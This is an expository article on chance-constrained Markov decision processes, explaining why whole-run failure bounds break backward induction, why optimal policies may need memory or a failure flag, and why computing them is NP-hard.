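# Chance-constrained Markov decision processes: why optimal policies need memory and why computing them is hard

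## Markov decision processes, failure bounds and the terms of complexity theory

A chance-constrained Markov decision process is a planning problem in which a decision-maker takes a sequence of actions with partly random outcomes. The aim is to maximize the average reward while keeping the probability of failure below a fixed number. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) describe an example from space exploration in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere of Mars, ground operators compared the probability of a safe landing with a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, to decide whether to correct the trajectory. A planner could instead subtract a penalty for a crash from the reward, but the people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit limit on the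 probability of failure, which a penalty chosen by feel does not provide.

### The process and its policies

A finite-horizon Markov decision process has a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a starting state $s_0$ and a horizon $h$, which is the number of decisions in a run. At each step the decision-maker sees the current state $s$, picks an action $a$ and collects a reward $r(s,a)$. The process then moves to a state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. It is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. The horizon, rewards and probabilities are known in advance, so the only difficulty is computing a good plan.

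A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy chooses from the current state and the time step alone, so a table with $|S|\cdot h$ entries describes it. A history-dependent policy may use everything observed so far, so its table may need an entry for each possible history. With ten states and two actions, there are $20^9$ possible histories before the tenth decision, about 500 billion. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, define an intermediate class of policies that use the time step, the state and the total reward collected so far.

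Policies also differ in whether they use chance. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a randomised policy may choose its action at random. Under a mixed policy, the decision-maker randomly picks one complete deterministic policy before the run and follows it throughout. Over a finite horizon, every randomised policy is equivalent to a mixed one, because the decision-maker can make all the random choices in advance, and the recorded results form a deterministic policy. The probability of any event under a randomised policy is therefore a weighted average of its probabilities under deterministic policies, and the same holds for expected reward. Xu and Mannor use this equivalence in one of their proofs.

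Engineers still often insist on deterministic policies. In *Vulcan*, a paper on the planning algorithm of the same name, Ayton and Williams (2018) give the usual reasons: randomised policies are hard to execute reliably, especially when several agents must coordinate, and mission planners find a deterministic plan easier to interpret and, if necessary, repeat.

### Backward induction

Without any limit on failure, a short calculation finds the best policy. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest expected reward that the decision-maker can still collect from state $s$ at step $k$ until the end of the run. Then $V_h(s)=0$ for every state, and for each earlier step

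$$V_k(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\sum_{s'\in S}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k+1}(s')\Big].$$

Backward induction fills in this table from the last decision to the first and records, for each state and step, an action that attains the maximum. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, this takes about 2,000 multiplications. The same problem has $2^{100}$ deterministic Markov policies, too many to compare one by one.

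The shortcut works for two reasons. First, rewards add up, so whatever the run collected before step $k$ only adds a constant to the total, and the best way to continue from $s$ is the same for every route into $s$. Second, each possible next state enters the sum separately, with a non-negative weight, so a better continuation from one state never requires a worse one from another. A single table of actions is therefore best from every state at once, and neither memory nor randomisation can improve on it.

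### Two kinds of failure

The chance-constrained problem keeps the objective and adds one condition:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} r(S_k,A_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{failure})\le\Delta .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $S_k$ and $A_k$ are the state and action at step $k$, and $\Delta$ is the permitted failure probability over the whole run. The literature defines failure in two ways.

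Unsafe-state failure means entering a state from a given unsafe set $F$ at any time in the run, so that the constraint reads

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(S_k\in F\ \text{for some}\ k\le h\big)\le\Delta .$$

*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2023) gives the example of a rover on a grid where some squares are a cliff. Suppose the track along the edge leaves time for ten measurements but carries a 2% chance of going over before the first one, while the inland track is safe and leaves time for four. The edge track yields 9.8 measurements on average, so a planner without a constraint takes it. If the failure probability can be at most $\Delta=1\%$, a deterministic policy has to go inland. A mixed policy can choose between the tracks with a fair coin, which gives a failure probability of exactly 1% and an average of 6.9 measurements. Two papers could therefore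 report different optimal values for this rover and both be right, if only one of them allows mixed policies.

Checking a given Markov policy against this constraint is easy. Its execution risk, the probability $\rho_k(s)$ that it fails from state $s$ at step $k$ onward, is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. If $s$ is safe and steps remain, it is

$$\rho_k(s)=\sum_{s'\in S}P\big(s'\mid s,\pi_k(s)\big)\,\rho_{k+1}(s'),$$

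with $\rho_h(s)=0$ for safe states at the end. The policy is acceptable if $\rho_0(s_0)\le\Delta$. One backward pass settles the matter, much as in backward induction but with no maximum to take. The hard part is choosing the policy.

The definition also leaves open what happens after a failure. Ayton and Williams treat it as the end of the mission, which suits a vehicle that is lost when it hits a rock. If the run continues, or if the objective is to minimise cost, the optimal policy can include deliberate failures. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives an example with two inputs. One costs nothing and makes the run unsafe. The other costs 1 and makes the run safe half of the time. If the run must be safe with a probability of at least one quarter, the lowest-cost randomised policy chooses the unsafe input on half of its runs. The paper avoids this by optimising over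 the safe runs only.

Cost-overrun failure concerns a total. Each action has a cost $c(s,a)$, and the run fails if the costs add up to more than a limit $d$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} c(S_k,A_k)>d\Big)\le\Delta .$$

Xu and Mannor give the example of a drive to the airport. The driver picks a route link by link, the time on each link is random, and the car must arrive before the plane leaves. The risk depends on the total time rather than on any single road, so a slow link does no harm after a quick start but makes the car late after a slow one. Xu and Mannor state the condition as total reward reaching a target, and they use the same total as objective and constraint. Reversing the sign turns a missed target into an overrun. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses the same form of condition with several cost limits at once and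 an infinite horizon over which later costs count for less.

Formally, unsafe-state failure is a special case of cost overrun in which each visit to an unsafe state costs 1 and the limit is zero. This case is very simple, though, so a theorem about cost overruns in general may have little bearing on it.

### Bounds on expected cost and bounds at each step

Two other constraints look similar and behave differently. The older and better-studied one, the constraint of what the literature calls a constrained Markov decision process, limits the expected total cost:

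$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} c(S_k,A_k)\Big]\le d .$$

Suppose the driver has 60 minutes. The motorway takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and 90 minutes otherwise, an average of 45; the back roads always take 55. A limit of 50 minutes on the expected time allows the motorway and rules out the back roads. A chance constraint with $\Delta=5\%$ does the reverse, because a driver who takes the motorway misses the plane one time in ten.

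An expected cost of at most $\Delta d$ guarantees the chance constraint because, by Markov's inequality, a non-negative total reaches $d$ with probability at most its expectation divided by $d$. For the driver, that means an expected journey of at most three minutes. Khonji notes that policies obtained this way can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. The two constraints coincide only in a special case. Ayton and Williams point out that if failure ends the run and costs 1, and nothing else has a cost, then the expected cost is the failure probability.

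The other similar constraint bounds the failure probability separately at each time step. With a limit of 1% per step, the probability that a 100-step run fails at some point can vary widely. If the same 1% of runs are unsafe at every step, it is 1%. If each step fails independently with probability 1%, it is $1-0.99^{100}$, about 63%. If each run has exactly one unsafe step, equally likely to be any of the 100, every run fails even though each step meets its 1% limit.

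Adding up the per-step probabilities gives a bound that errs on the safe side, since by Boole's inequality

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(S_k\in F\ \text{for some}\ k\big)\ \le\ \sum_{k}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(S_k\in F).$$

Ono and colleagues replace the left side with the right and require the sum to stay below $\Delta$. They do this because the sum is the expected number of unsafe steps, which adds up over time just as reward does, whereas the whole-run probability does not. The gap between the two depends on how failures cluster. For independent failures, Ono and colleagues cite a gap of the order of $\Delta^2$, which is negligible when $\Delta$ is small. But if a rover has a 1% chance of sliding into an unsafe hollow and staying there for ten steps, this adds 10% to the sum, and a planner using the sum will reject routes that the original constraint allows.

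### Terms from complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. It usually works with yes-or-no questions. Here the question is whether a policy exists with expected reward at least $v$ and failure probability at most $\Delta$. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning at most about $n^k$ steps for an input of size $n$ and some fixed $k$. The class NP contains the questions for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly.

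A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y then yields a fast algorithm for X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Because reductions can be chained, one can prove a new problem NP-hard by reducing a known NP-hard problem to it. A reduction in the other direction, from a planning problem to a hard problem, would not show that planning is hard.

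The known hard problem in much of this literature is the knapsack problem. Given $n$ items with values $v_i$ and weights $w_i$, a weight limit $W$ and a target $V$, the problem is to decide whether some set of items has total weight at most $W$ and total value at least $V$. If items could be split, packing them in decreasing order of value per unit of weight and cutting the last one to fit would maximize the total value. This method can fail when items must be taken whole. Suppose the limit is 10 and there are three items, one of weight 6 and value 7 and two of weight 5 and value 5 each. The first item has the best ratio, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others and gives a total value of 7, while the other two together give 10.

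NP-hardness rules out a fast exact algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but it was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI. NP-hard problems do not necessarily need exponential time, although people often describe them that way. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem about satisfying logical formulas, whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential $2^{cn}$ in the number $n$ of variables. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for subset sum, which is the knapsack problem with each item's value equal to its weight. The best methods for subset sum still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps.

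Some NP-hard problems can be solved quickly when the numbers in them are small. A knapsack problem with $n$ items and weight limit $W$ can be solved exactly in about $nW$ steps, using a table with one row per item and one column per weight from 0 to $W$. This running time is called pseudo-polynomial because it is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in the number of digits needed to write them. For example, a limit of one trillion has only thirteen digits, but the table needs about a trillion columns.

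The alternative is to accept a policy that is slightly worse than the best. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS, takes any $\varepsilon>0$ and returns a solution that satisfies the constraint and achieves at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best possible value, in time polynomial in both the input size and $1/\varepsilon$. This ratio requires non-negative rewards, which Khonji assumes. A bicriteria approximation has a weaker guarantee, because it may miss both the constraint and the optimal value, each by a stated small amount. With $\Delta=1\%$ and a permitted excess of one percentage point, it may return a policy that fails twice as often as the planner allowed.

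### Origins

Chance constraints began in operations research, with a 1958 paper by Charnes, Cooper and Symonds on heating oil. A year later, Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) set out a general method for planning over time under uncertainty, which already included the search for rules that make a sequence of decisions. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) describes a chance constraint as one that a plan may violate with up to a specified probability. Miller and Wagner's *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) restricts the joint probability of several events. A bound on the probability of failure over a whole run is a restriction of this kind, with one event for each time step.

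Ono and colleagues trace chance-constrained dynamic programming to water-management studies of the 1970s, which they consider specific to that field and short on theoretical justification. Ayton and Williams cite Rossman's 1977 work for the chance-constrained Markov decision process itself. Some of this early literature used what Ono and colleagues describe as "reliability constraints", which limited the expected number of failures (the sum in Boole's inequality) rather than the probability of at least one failure, the quantity bounded now.

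In 2011 Xu and Mannor wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had investigated the chance-constrained formulation for finite-horizon processes or for infinite-horizon processes with discounted rewards. That claim is too strong given the work on reservoirs, but it seems right about the problem's computational complexity. They proved the finite-horizon problem NP-hard and, for whole-number rewards, gave an algorithm that solves it exactly in pseudo-polynomial time. Both results concern cost-overrun failure and do not necessarily apply to the rover and its cliff, because the problem's difficulty depends on both the definition of failure and the policy class.

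## Why backward induction on the original states fails

Backward induction chooses the best action in each state separately. A bound on the failure probability of the whole run prevents this, because it limits the total risk of failure across all possible futures. The best action in one state can therefore depend on the risks that the policy takes in states the same run never visits.

### Three states and one bound

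Suppose a run moves from its start to state 1, 2 or 3, with probability 1/3 each. There the decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing and never fails, and a risky one. The risky action earns 60 in state 1, 100 in state 2 and 120 in state 3, and it leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. The decision-maker collects the reward whether or not the action fails, and then the run ends.

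With two actions in each of three states, there are eight deterministic policies. A policy's expected reward is a third of the sum of the rewards for the actions it selects, and its failure probability is a third of the sum of those actions' failure probabilities.

| Takes the risk in | Expected reward | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| no state | 0 | 0 |
| state 1 | 20.0 | 0.033 |
| state 2 | 33.3 | 0.067 |
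| state 3 | 40.0 | 0.100 |
| states 1 and 2 | 53.3 | 0.100 |
| states 1 and 3 | 60.0 | 0.133 |
| states 2 and 3 | 73.3 | 0.167 |
| all three | 93.3 | 0.200 |

If Δ = 1/6, the bound rules out taking the risk in all three states. The best policy takes it in states 2 and 3 and plays safe in state 1, even though the risky action in state 1 is the least dangerous of the three and earns the most per unit of risk. When the bound is tightened to Δ = 0.1, the best policy takes the risk in states 1 and 2 and earns 53.3. The best action in state 1 has changed from safe to risky because the planner became less tolerant of failure, though state 1 itself is the same. As Δ falls from 0.2 to zero, the best action in state 1 switches five times.

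Ignoring the bound Δ = 1/6 gives a failure probability of 0.2, which is too high. Imposing the bound separately in each state allows the risky action only in state 1, for an expected reward of 20. This policy is feasible, but it uses only a fifth of the permitted risk and earns about a quarter of the best policy's reward. The whole-run bound limits only the average of the three states' risks, so one state may exceed it if the others are far enough below it.

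Ayton and Williams describe the constraint as coupling all the actions and outcomes in a policy. A search that has explored only one branch cannot determine whether an action there is acceptable, because that depends on the rest of the policy.

### The principle of optimality

The example violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that, whatever the first state and the first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy are optimal for the state that results. A planner who arrives in state 3 and solves the problem again from there with Δ = 1/6 finds a risk of 0.3 unacceptable and plays safe. The same happens in state 2, while in state 1 the planner now takes the risk that the original policy avoided. Replanning therefore reverses all three decisions, and the literature calls such a problem time inconsistent.

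The standard counterexample comes from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). It bounds the long-run frequency of bad states rather than the probability of failure, but the mechanism is the same. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through it numerically in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. With probability one half, the process enters a group of states that it never leaves and in which it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the planner decides. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where action $a$ earns 10 per step from then on and action $b$ earns 20 but puts the process in bad states 10% of the time. The expected frequency of bad states must not exceed 12.5%. A planner who starts in $y$ chooses $b$. A planner who starts one step earlier has to choose $a$, because with $b$ the expected frequency would be 15%, the average of 20% and 10%.

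*On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that every problem with a target to reach and an unsafe set to avoid branches as this example does, because different runs end in groups of states that cannot be reached from one another.

Chong and colleagues show that a weaker form of the principle still holds. The optimal policy remains optimal at $y$ if the planner replaces the bound there with a residual bound, which is the risk that the other branches leave unused. In Haviv's example the residual bound is 5%, because the average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%. The same arithmetic in the three-state example gives residual bounds of 0, 0.2 and 0.3 in states 1, 2 and 3, and under these the policy that earns 73.3 is optimal in every state. But the residual bounds depend on the policy the planner is trying to find. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation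 of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, avoid this problem by solving each later subproblem for every possible threshold, which makes the remaining risk budget part of the state.

Chow and Pavone consider time inconsistency a defect of the policy, not just a nuisance for the algorithm. They call it irrational to assess risk only from the standpoint of the first stage, and they include probability constraints in this criticism. Haviv blamed the form of the constraint, and Chong and colleagues give an example that supports him. A person must spend no more than 30% of the time broke, on average, and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because such an unlikely state barely affects the average. Similarly, under a chance constraint with Δ = 1% and no risk elsewhere, a policy may do anything in a state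 that it reaches with probability below 1%.

Haviv proposes requiring the bound to hold on every path instead of on average. No policy meets this requirement in his own example, because half of the paths lead to the group with 20% bad states. In the three-state example, imposing the bound in each state reduces the reward by nearly three quarters. An operator who is responsible for a mission as a whole, as assessed before it starts, has little reason to accept such a loss. Haviv's objection is stronger when somebody can revise the plan midway, because then nobody will follow the original policy. Revising the plan with a fresh bound each time can also be dangerous, because a planner who uses up the whole bound on each next move is in effect limiting only the risk per step.

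Chance constraints at least avoid an anomaly that Chow and Pavone find with average value at risk, the mean cost in the worst cases. They construct a problem whose risk is acceptable in both states that can follow the start but unacceptable at the start. This cannot happen with a failure probability. If the first step carries no risk, the failure probability at the start is an average of those in the states that follow, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

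### Finding the policy and needing memory

Backward induction can fail even when the best deterministic policy needs no memory. In the three-state example, it cannot find the best deterministic policy, although that policy is an ordinary Markov policy. Memory would not improve the policy, because only one history leads to each state.

In other problems, the best deterministic policy is not Markov. Suppose the run passes through state $a$ or state $b$, with equal probability, and then reaches state $c$. In $c$, a risky action earns 100 and fails with probability 0.2, a safe action earns nothing, and Δ = 0.1. A deterministic Markov policy must always choose the same action in $c$. Always taking the risk would exceed Δ, so the policy has to play safe and earns nothing. A deterministic policy with memory can take the risk only after $a$, which fails with probability 0.1 and earns 50 on average.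 Memory is useful here only as a substitute for randomisation, since a Markov policy that takes the risk in $c$ with probability 0.5 does equally well. Randomisation can also improve the three-state result, from 73.3 to 80.

A policy may also need memory that randomization cannot replace. If a run continues after a failure, further risks no longer add to the failure probability, so the best action may depend on whether the run has already failed.

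Recent papers tend to mention only the need for memory, but the three-state example shows that backward induction can fail even when a Markov policy is optimal. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, correctly say that whole-run constraints may make the optimal policy non-Markov and that classical algorithms therefore do not apply directly. They also identify a complication specific to infinite horizons with discounting. The best action in a given state can change over time, because a late cost counts for less than an early one while a late failure counts in full. They handle this by including the current discount factor in the state.

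### Checking a policy is easy, choosing one is not

The backward pass that gives the execution risk of a fixed policy also works if a state causes failure only some of the time, which is the case Khonji allows for. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the run fails while it is in state $s$. Then

$$\rho_k(s)=q(s)+\big(1-q(s)\big)\sum_{s'\in S}P\big(s'\mid s,\pi_k(s)\big)\,\rho_{k+1}(s'),\qquad \rho_h(s)=q(s).$$

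The run either fails now or survives and may fail later. If a rover has a 2% chance of failing where it stands and a 5% chance of failing later given that it survives, its execution risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%. When $q(s)$ is always 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the recursion for states that are either safe or unsafe.

Choosing the best action at each step works for either criterion on its own. Taking the minimum over actions in the recursion gives the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve, which shows whether the problem has a solution. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses the equivalent recursion for the highest probability of safety. The ordinary recursion for $V_k$ gives the highest reward. In the three-state example, the policy that minimises the failure probability never takes a risk, while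 the policy that maximises the reward always does.

The constrained problem needs something in between, and one number per state is not enough to find it. Backward induction would have to keep a list of attainable pairs of reward and risk for each state, and combine the lists of all the successors at the state before them. Three states with two pairs each give eight combinations, and $n$ such states give $2^n$. A planner can discard a combination if another earns more at no greater risk, but here that removes only one of the eight, the policy that takes the risk in state 3 alone. Choosing among the others is a knapsack problem, with states as items and risks as weights. Khonji notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a horizon of two.

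### Putting a price on failure

A common way to handle a constraint is to move it into the objective. The planner chooses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, which acts as a price on failure probability, and looks for the policy that maximises reward net of that price. Schmid and colleagues write the problem in this form. In terms of reward, it reads

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} r(S_k,A_k)+\lambda\prod_{k=0}^{h}\mathbf{1}\{S_k\notin F\}\Big]-\lambda(1-\Delta).$$

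The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{S_k\notin F\}$ is 1 if the state at step $k$ is safe and 0 otherwise. The product of these indicators over all steps is 1 only if every state of the run was safe, so its expected value is the probability of a safe run. The last term is constant, so it does not affect the choice of policy.

The expression adds a final bonus to the ordinary reward. Backward induction can handle a final bonus that depends only on the last state, because it starts from a table of final values $V_h(s)$ with one entry per state. This bonus also depends on whether the earlier states were safe. Suppose two rovers finish at the same base camp, but one stayed on safe ground throughout and the other crossed an unsafe slope on the way. The first should receive the bonus $\lambda$ and the second nothing, although their last states are identical.

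This obstacle disappears if runs cannot leave the unsafe set. As *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* explains, the product then equals its last factor, $\mathbf{1}\{S_h\notin F\}$, because a run that ends in a safe state must have been safe all along. If runs can leave the unsafe set, adding a binary failure flag to the state has the same effect. The paper's problem counts the cost of safe runs only, so the state must also include the accumulated cost.

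Once the product is removed, backward induction can solve the problem for any fixed penalty $\lambda$ on failure, but it may still miss the policy that the planner wants. In the three-state example, failure ends the run, so the product causes no trouble. The risky action is worthwhile in state 1 if $60-0.1\lambda>0$, that is, if $\lambda$ is below 600. The threshold is 500 in state 2 and 400 in state 3, so as $\lambda$ rises, the policy stops taking the risk first in state 3, then in state 2 and finally in state 1. The best deterministic policy for Δ = 1/6 takes the risk in states 2 and 3 but not in state 1. This would require $\lambda$ to be both at least 600 and at most 400, which is impossible. The best feasible policy that any $\lambda$ can produce takes the risk in states 1 and 2 and earns 53.3 instead of 73.3.

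### Which penalties backward induction can handle

A price is only one kind of penalty. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, ask which others would allow the classical recursion. They add a penalty $\zeta(p)$ to the expected cost, where $p$ is the probability that the whole run is safe and $\zeta$ is any function. Let $p_{k+1}(s')$ be the probability of staying safe from state $s'$ at step $k+1$ onward. Their condition is that the penalty commutes with the expectation over the next state:

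$$\zeta\big(\mathbb{E}[\,p_{k+1}(S_{k+1})\,]\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\zeta\big(p_{k+1}(S_{k+1})\big)\big].$$

The left side applies the penalty to an average over all branches, while the right side applies a penalty to each branch and averages the results. Only the second form lets the planner minimise separately in each next state, as backward induction requires. Wang and Gros prove that the recursion gives an optimal policy whenever the condition holds. They show that the condition holds for penalties of the form $\lambda p+c$, with constants $\lambda$ and $c$, and suggest that it may hold for no others.

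A strict bound on the failure probability corresponds to a penalty of 0 if $p\ge 1-\Delta$ and infinity otherwise. This penalty violates the condition, as the three-state example shows. Under the policy that takes the risk in states 2 and 3, the probabilities of staying safe in the three states are 1, 0.8 and 0.7. Their average is 5/6, exactly what Δ = 1/6 requires, so the penalty on the average is 0. But 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 5/6, so two of the three penalties are infinite and so is their average. Backward induction with this penalty would in effect impose the whole-run bound separately in every state, so it would reject the optimal policy and return the one that takes the risk in state 1 only.

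Wang and Gros appear to contradict Schmid and colleagues. A fixed penalty has the form that Wang and Gros permit, so by their account the recursion on the original states should work, but Schmid and colleagues say it does not. The two papers treat costs after a failure differently. Wang and Gros add up future costs over safe next states only, so a run stops incurring costs once it fails. Schmid and colleagues let the run continue and count all its costs. Under Wang and Gros's convention, a run that is still going must have been safe so far, so the policy doesn't need to remember whether the run has failed.

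### A probability distribution as the state

For the strict bound, Wang and Gros enlarge the state instead. Alongside the current state they carry a function $\mu_k$, where $\mu_k(s)$ is the probability that the run has been safe so far and is in state $s$ at step $k$. With finitely many states, it follows the rule

$$\mu_{k+1}(s')=\sum_{s\notin F}\mu_k(s)\,P\big(s'\mid s,\pi_k(s)\big)\qquad\text{for } s'\notin F.$$

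Although the current state is random, fixing the policy determines the entire sequence of functions $\mu_k$ in advance. The sum of $\mu_h(s)$ over the safe states is the probability of a safe run, so the chance constraint is a condition on the final function alone. In the three-state example, $\mu_1$ is 1/3 in each state. Taking the risky actions in states 2 and 3 leaves a probability of (1 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 5/6 on safe states.

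This adds information about the other branches, which the original state lacks. However, Wang and Gros's recursion has a gap. It chooses one action at a time, for one current state and one function, but the next function depends on the actions in *all* states that the run might occupy, as the sum above shows. For example, computing $\mu_2$ requires the actions in states 1 and 2 as well as the decision to take the risk in state 3. In their worked example, a two-step problem on a line, the second action enters the function as the same number for every position, although the policy is supposed to choose it after observing the position.

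Choosing a complete decision rule at each step, with one action for every state, closes the gap. The choice then no longer depends on the current state, and the problem becomes deterministic control of the probability distribution over states. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues had already described this formulation for a probability constraint on the final state in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010). They showed that such a constraint makes the problem time inconsistent with the usual state, and that using the distribution as the state restores consistency.

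The problem remains hard in both versions. In the three-state example, choosing a complete rule means comparing the same eight policies as before, and with $n$ states and two actions there are $2^n$ rules at every step. If the states form a continuum, the distribution has infinitely many dimensions. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, call the computation generally intractable and add that the resulting strategies hold for only one value of the bound, so changing the bound means starting again. Their alternative is to carry the level of the constraint as an extra state variable, which takes one number per constraint instead of a whole distribution.

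## Remembering whether failure has already happened

When $\lambda$ is fixed, to award the final bonus $\lambda$ correctly the planner needs to remember only whether the run has already failed. This is far less information than a probability distribution over states.

This fact matters when a run continues after a failure. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* gives the example of a building that should stay at 23 °C in summer. If it warms to 26 °C, the run counts as a failure, but the cooling system can still bring the temperature back down. The building is then in the same state as one that never overheated, even though its run can no longer satisfy the constraint.

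### The flag and its update rule

Schmid and colleagues extend the state with a failure flag $b_k$, which is 1 while the run is still safe and 0 once it has failed. It starts at $b_0=\mathbf{1}\{s_0\notin F\}$, and after each move the planner updates it by the rule

$$b_{k+1}=b_k\cdot\mathbf{1}\{S_{k+1}\notin F\}.$$

If a run visits two safe states, then an unsafe one and then another safe one, the flag takes the values 1, 1, 0 and 0. It can never return to 1, because every later value is a multiple of zero. Applying the rule from the first step to the last shows that $b_h$ equals the product of all the safety indicators, so that

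$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[b_h]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\prod_{k=0}^{h}\mathbf{1}\{S_k\notin F\}\Big]=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{no failure}).$$

The chance constraint becomes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[b_h]\ge 1-\Delta$, which concerns only the last augmented state.

The pair of state and flag is Markov, since the new flag depends only on the old flag and the new state. Its transition probabilities are

$$\tilde P\big((s',b')\mid(s,b),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if } b'=b\cdot\mathbf{1}\{s'\notin F\},\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

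Adding the flag at most doubles the number of states. An unsafe state never occurs with a flag of 1, so a problem with ten states, two of them unsafe, grows to 18 states.

For a fixed price $\lambda$, ordinary backward induction now works. In terms of reward, the recursion of Schmid and colleagues starts from $J_h(s,b)=\lambda b$ and continues with

$$J_k(s,b)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\sum_{s'\in S}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J_{k+1}\big(s',\,b\cdot\mathbf{1}\{s'\notin F\}\big)\Big].$$

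When $b=0$, the bonus is already lost, so $J_k(s,0)$ is the unconstrained value $V_k(s)$. After a failure, the optimal policy therefore maximises reward, whatever $\lambda$ is. Schmid and colleagues compute this half of the table once and recompute only the other half when they change $\lambda$. They report that this makes their algorithm slightly faster than the older method of Ono and colleagues, which has to recompute the whole table.

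For a fixed penalty for failure, Schmid and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy using only the time step, the state and the flag is at least as good as any policy that uses the full history. The policy need not depend on when, where or how often the run failed. To meet the bound, they search for the right penalty and, where necessary, mix two such policies at random.

If the planner must use a deterministic policy, the flag may not provide enough memory. In the earlier example with states $a$, $b$ and $c$, no run has failed by the time it reaches $c$, so the flag is 1 on both routes and cannot replace the memory of the route.

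### A run that may already have failed

In the following example, choosing actions at random cannot replace the flag. A run reaches state $m$ through an unsafe state with probability 0.1 and by a safe route otherwise. In $m$, a risky action saves 10 compared with the cautious one but leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.5. The bound is Δ = 0.1, so reaching $m$ already uses up all the permitted risk.

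Consider a policy that does not know the route and takes the risky action with probability $p$. Its failure probability is

$$0.1+0.9\times 0.5\,p,$$

which exceeds 0.1 unless $p=0$. Without the flag, then, the planner can save nothing, even with randomisation.

With the flag, the policy takes the risky action only in runs that have already failed. This saves 10 in a tenth of the runs, or 1 on average. The failure probability remains 0.1, because a run with two violations still counts as one failed run. No policy can save more, since any risk in a run that is still safe would push the failure probability above the bound.

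The recursion finds this policy easily. With the flag at 0, the risky action saves 10 and loses nothing. With the flag at 1, it saves 10 but loses the bonus half the time, so it is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below 20. Any $\lambda$ above 20 therefore gives the optimal policy.

The flag's advantage shrinks as the bound loosens. At Δ = 0.145, a policy without the flag can take the risky action in a tenth of all runs, which saves 1 on average. A policy with the flag can take it in every run that has already failed and in a tenth of the others, which saves 1.9 on average. At Δ = 0.55, both policies can take it in every run and save 10.

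### Why absorbing failures need no flag

The flag is unnecessary if runs cannot leave the unsafe set or if failure ends them, because the current state then shows whether the run has failed. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) treats runs that end on failure. Its application is a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the liquid level and the concentrations must stay within limits.

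Geibel and Wysotzki assign a cost of 1 to the transition from the error state to an extra final state. Each failed run makes this transition once, so the expected total cost equals the failure probability, as in the special case mentioned earlier.

The same accounting works for runs that continue after a failure, provided that only the first violation costs anything. The flag identifies this violation, because $b_k-b_{k+1}$ is 1 at the step where the run first becomes unsafe and 0 at every other step. For a run that starts in a safe state, the differences add up to

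$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}(b_k-b_{k+1})=b_0-b_h=1-b_h,$$

which is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. Cordiano and colleagues use this difference to write the chance constraint as a limit on an expected total cost, which also works for infinite horizons, where there is no last step. The reformulation is exact. It brings the problem into the well-studied class of constrained Markov decision processes, at the price of one extra bit in the state.

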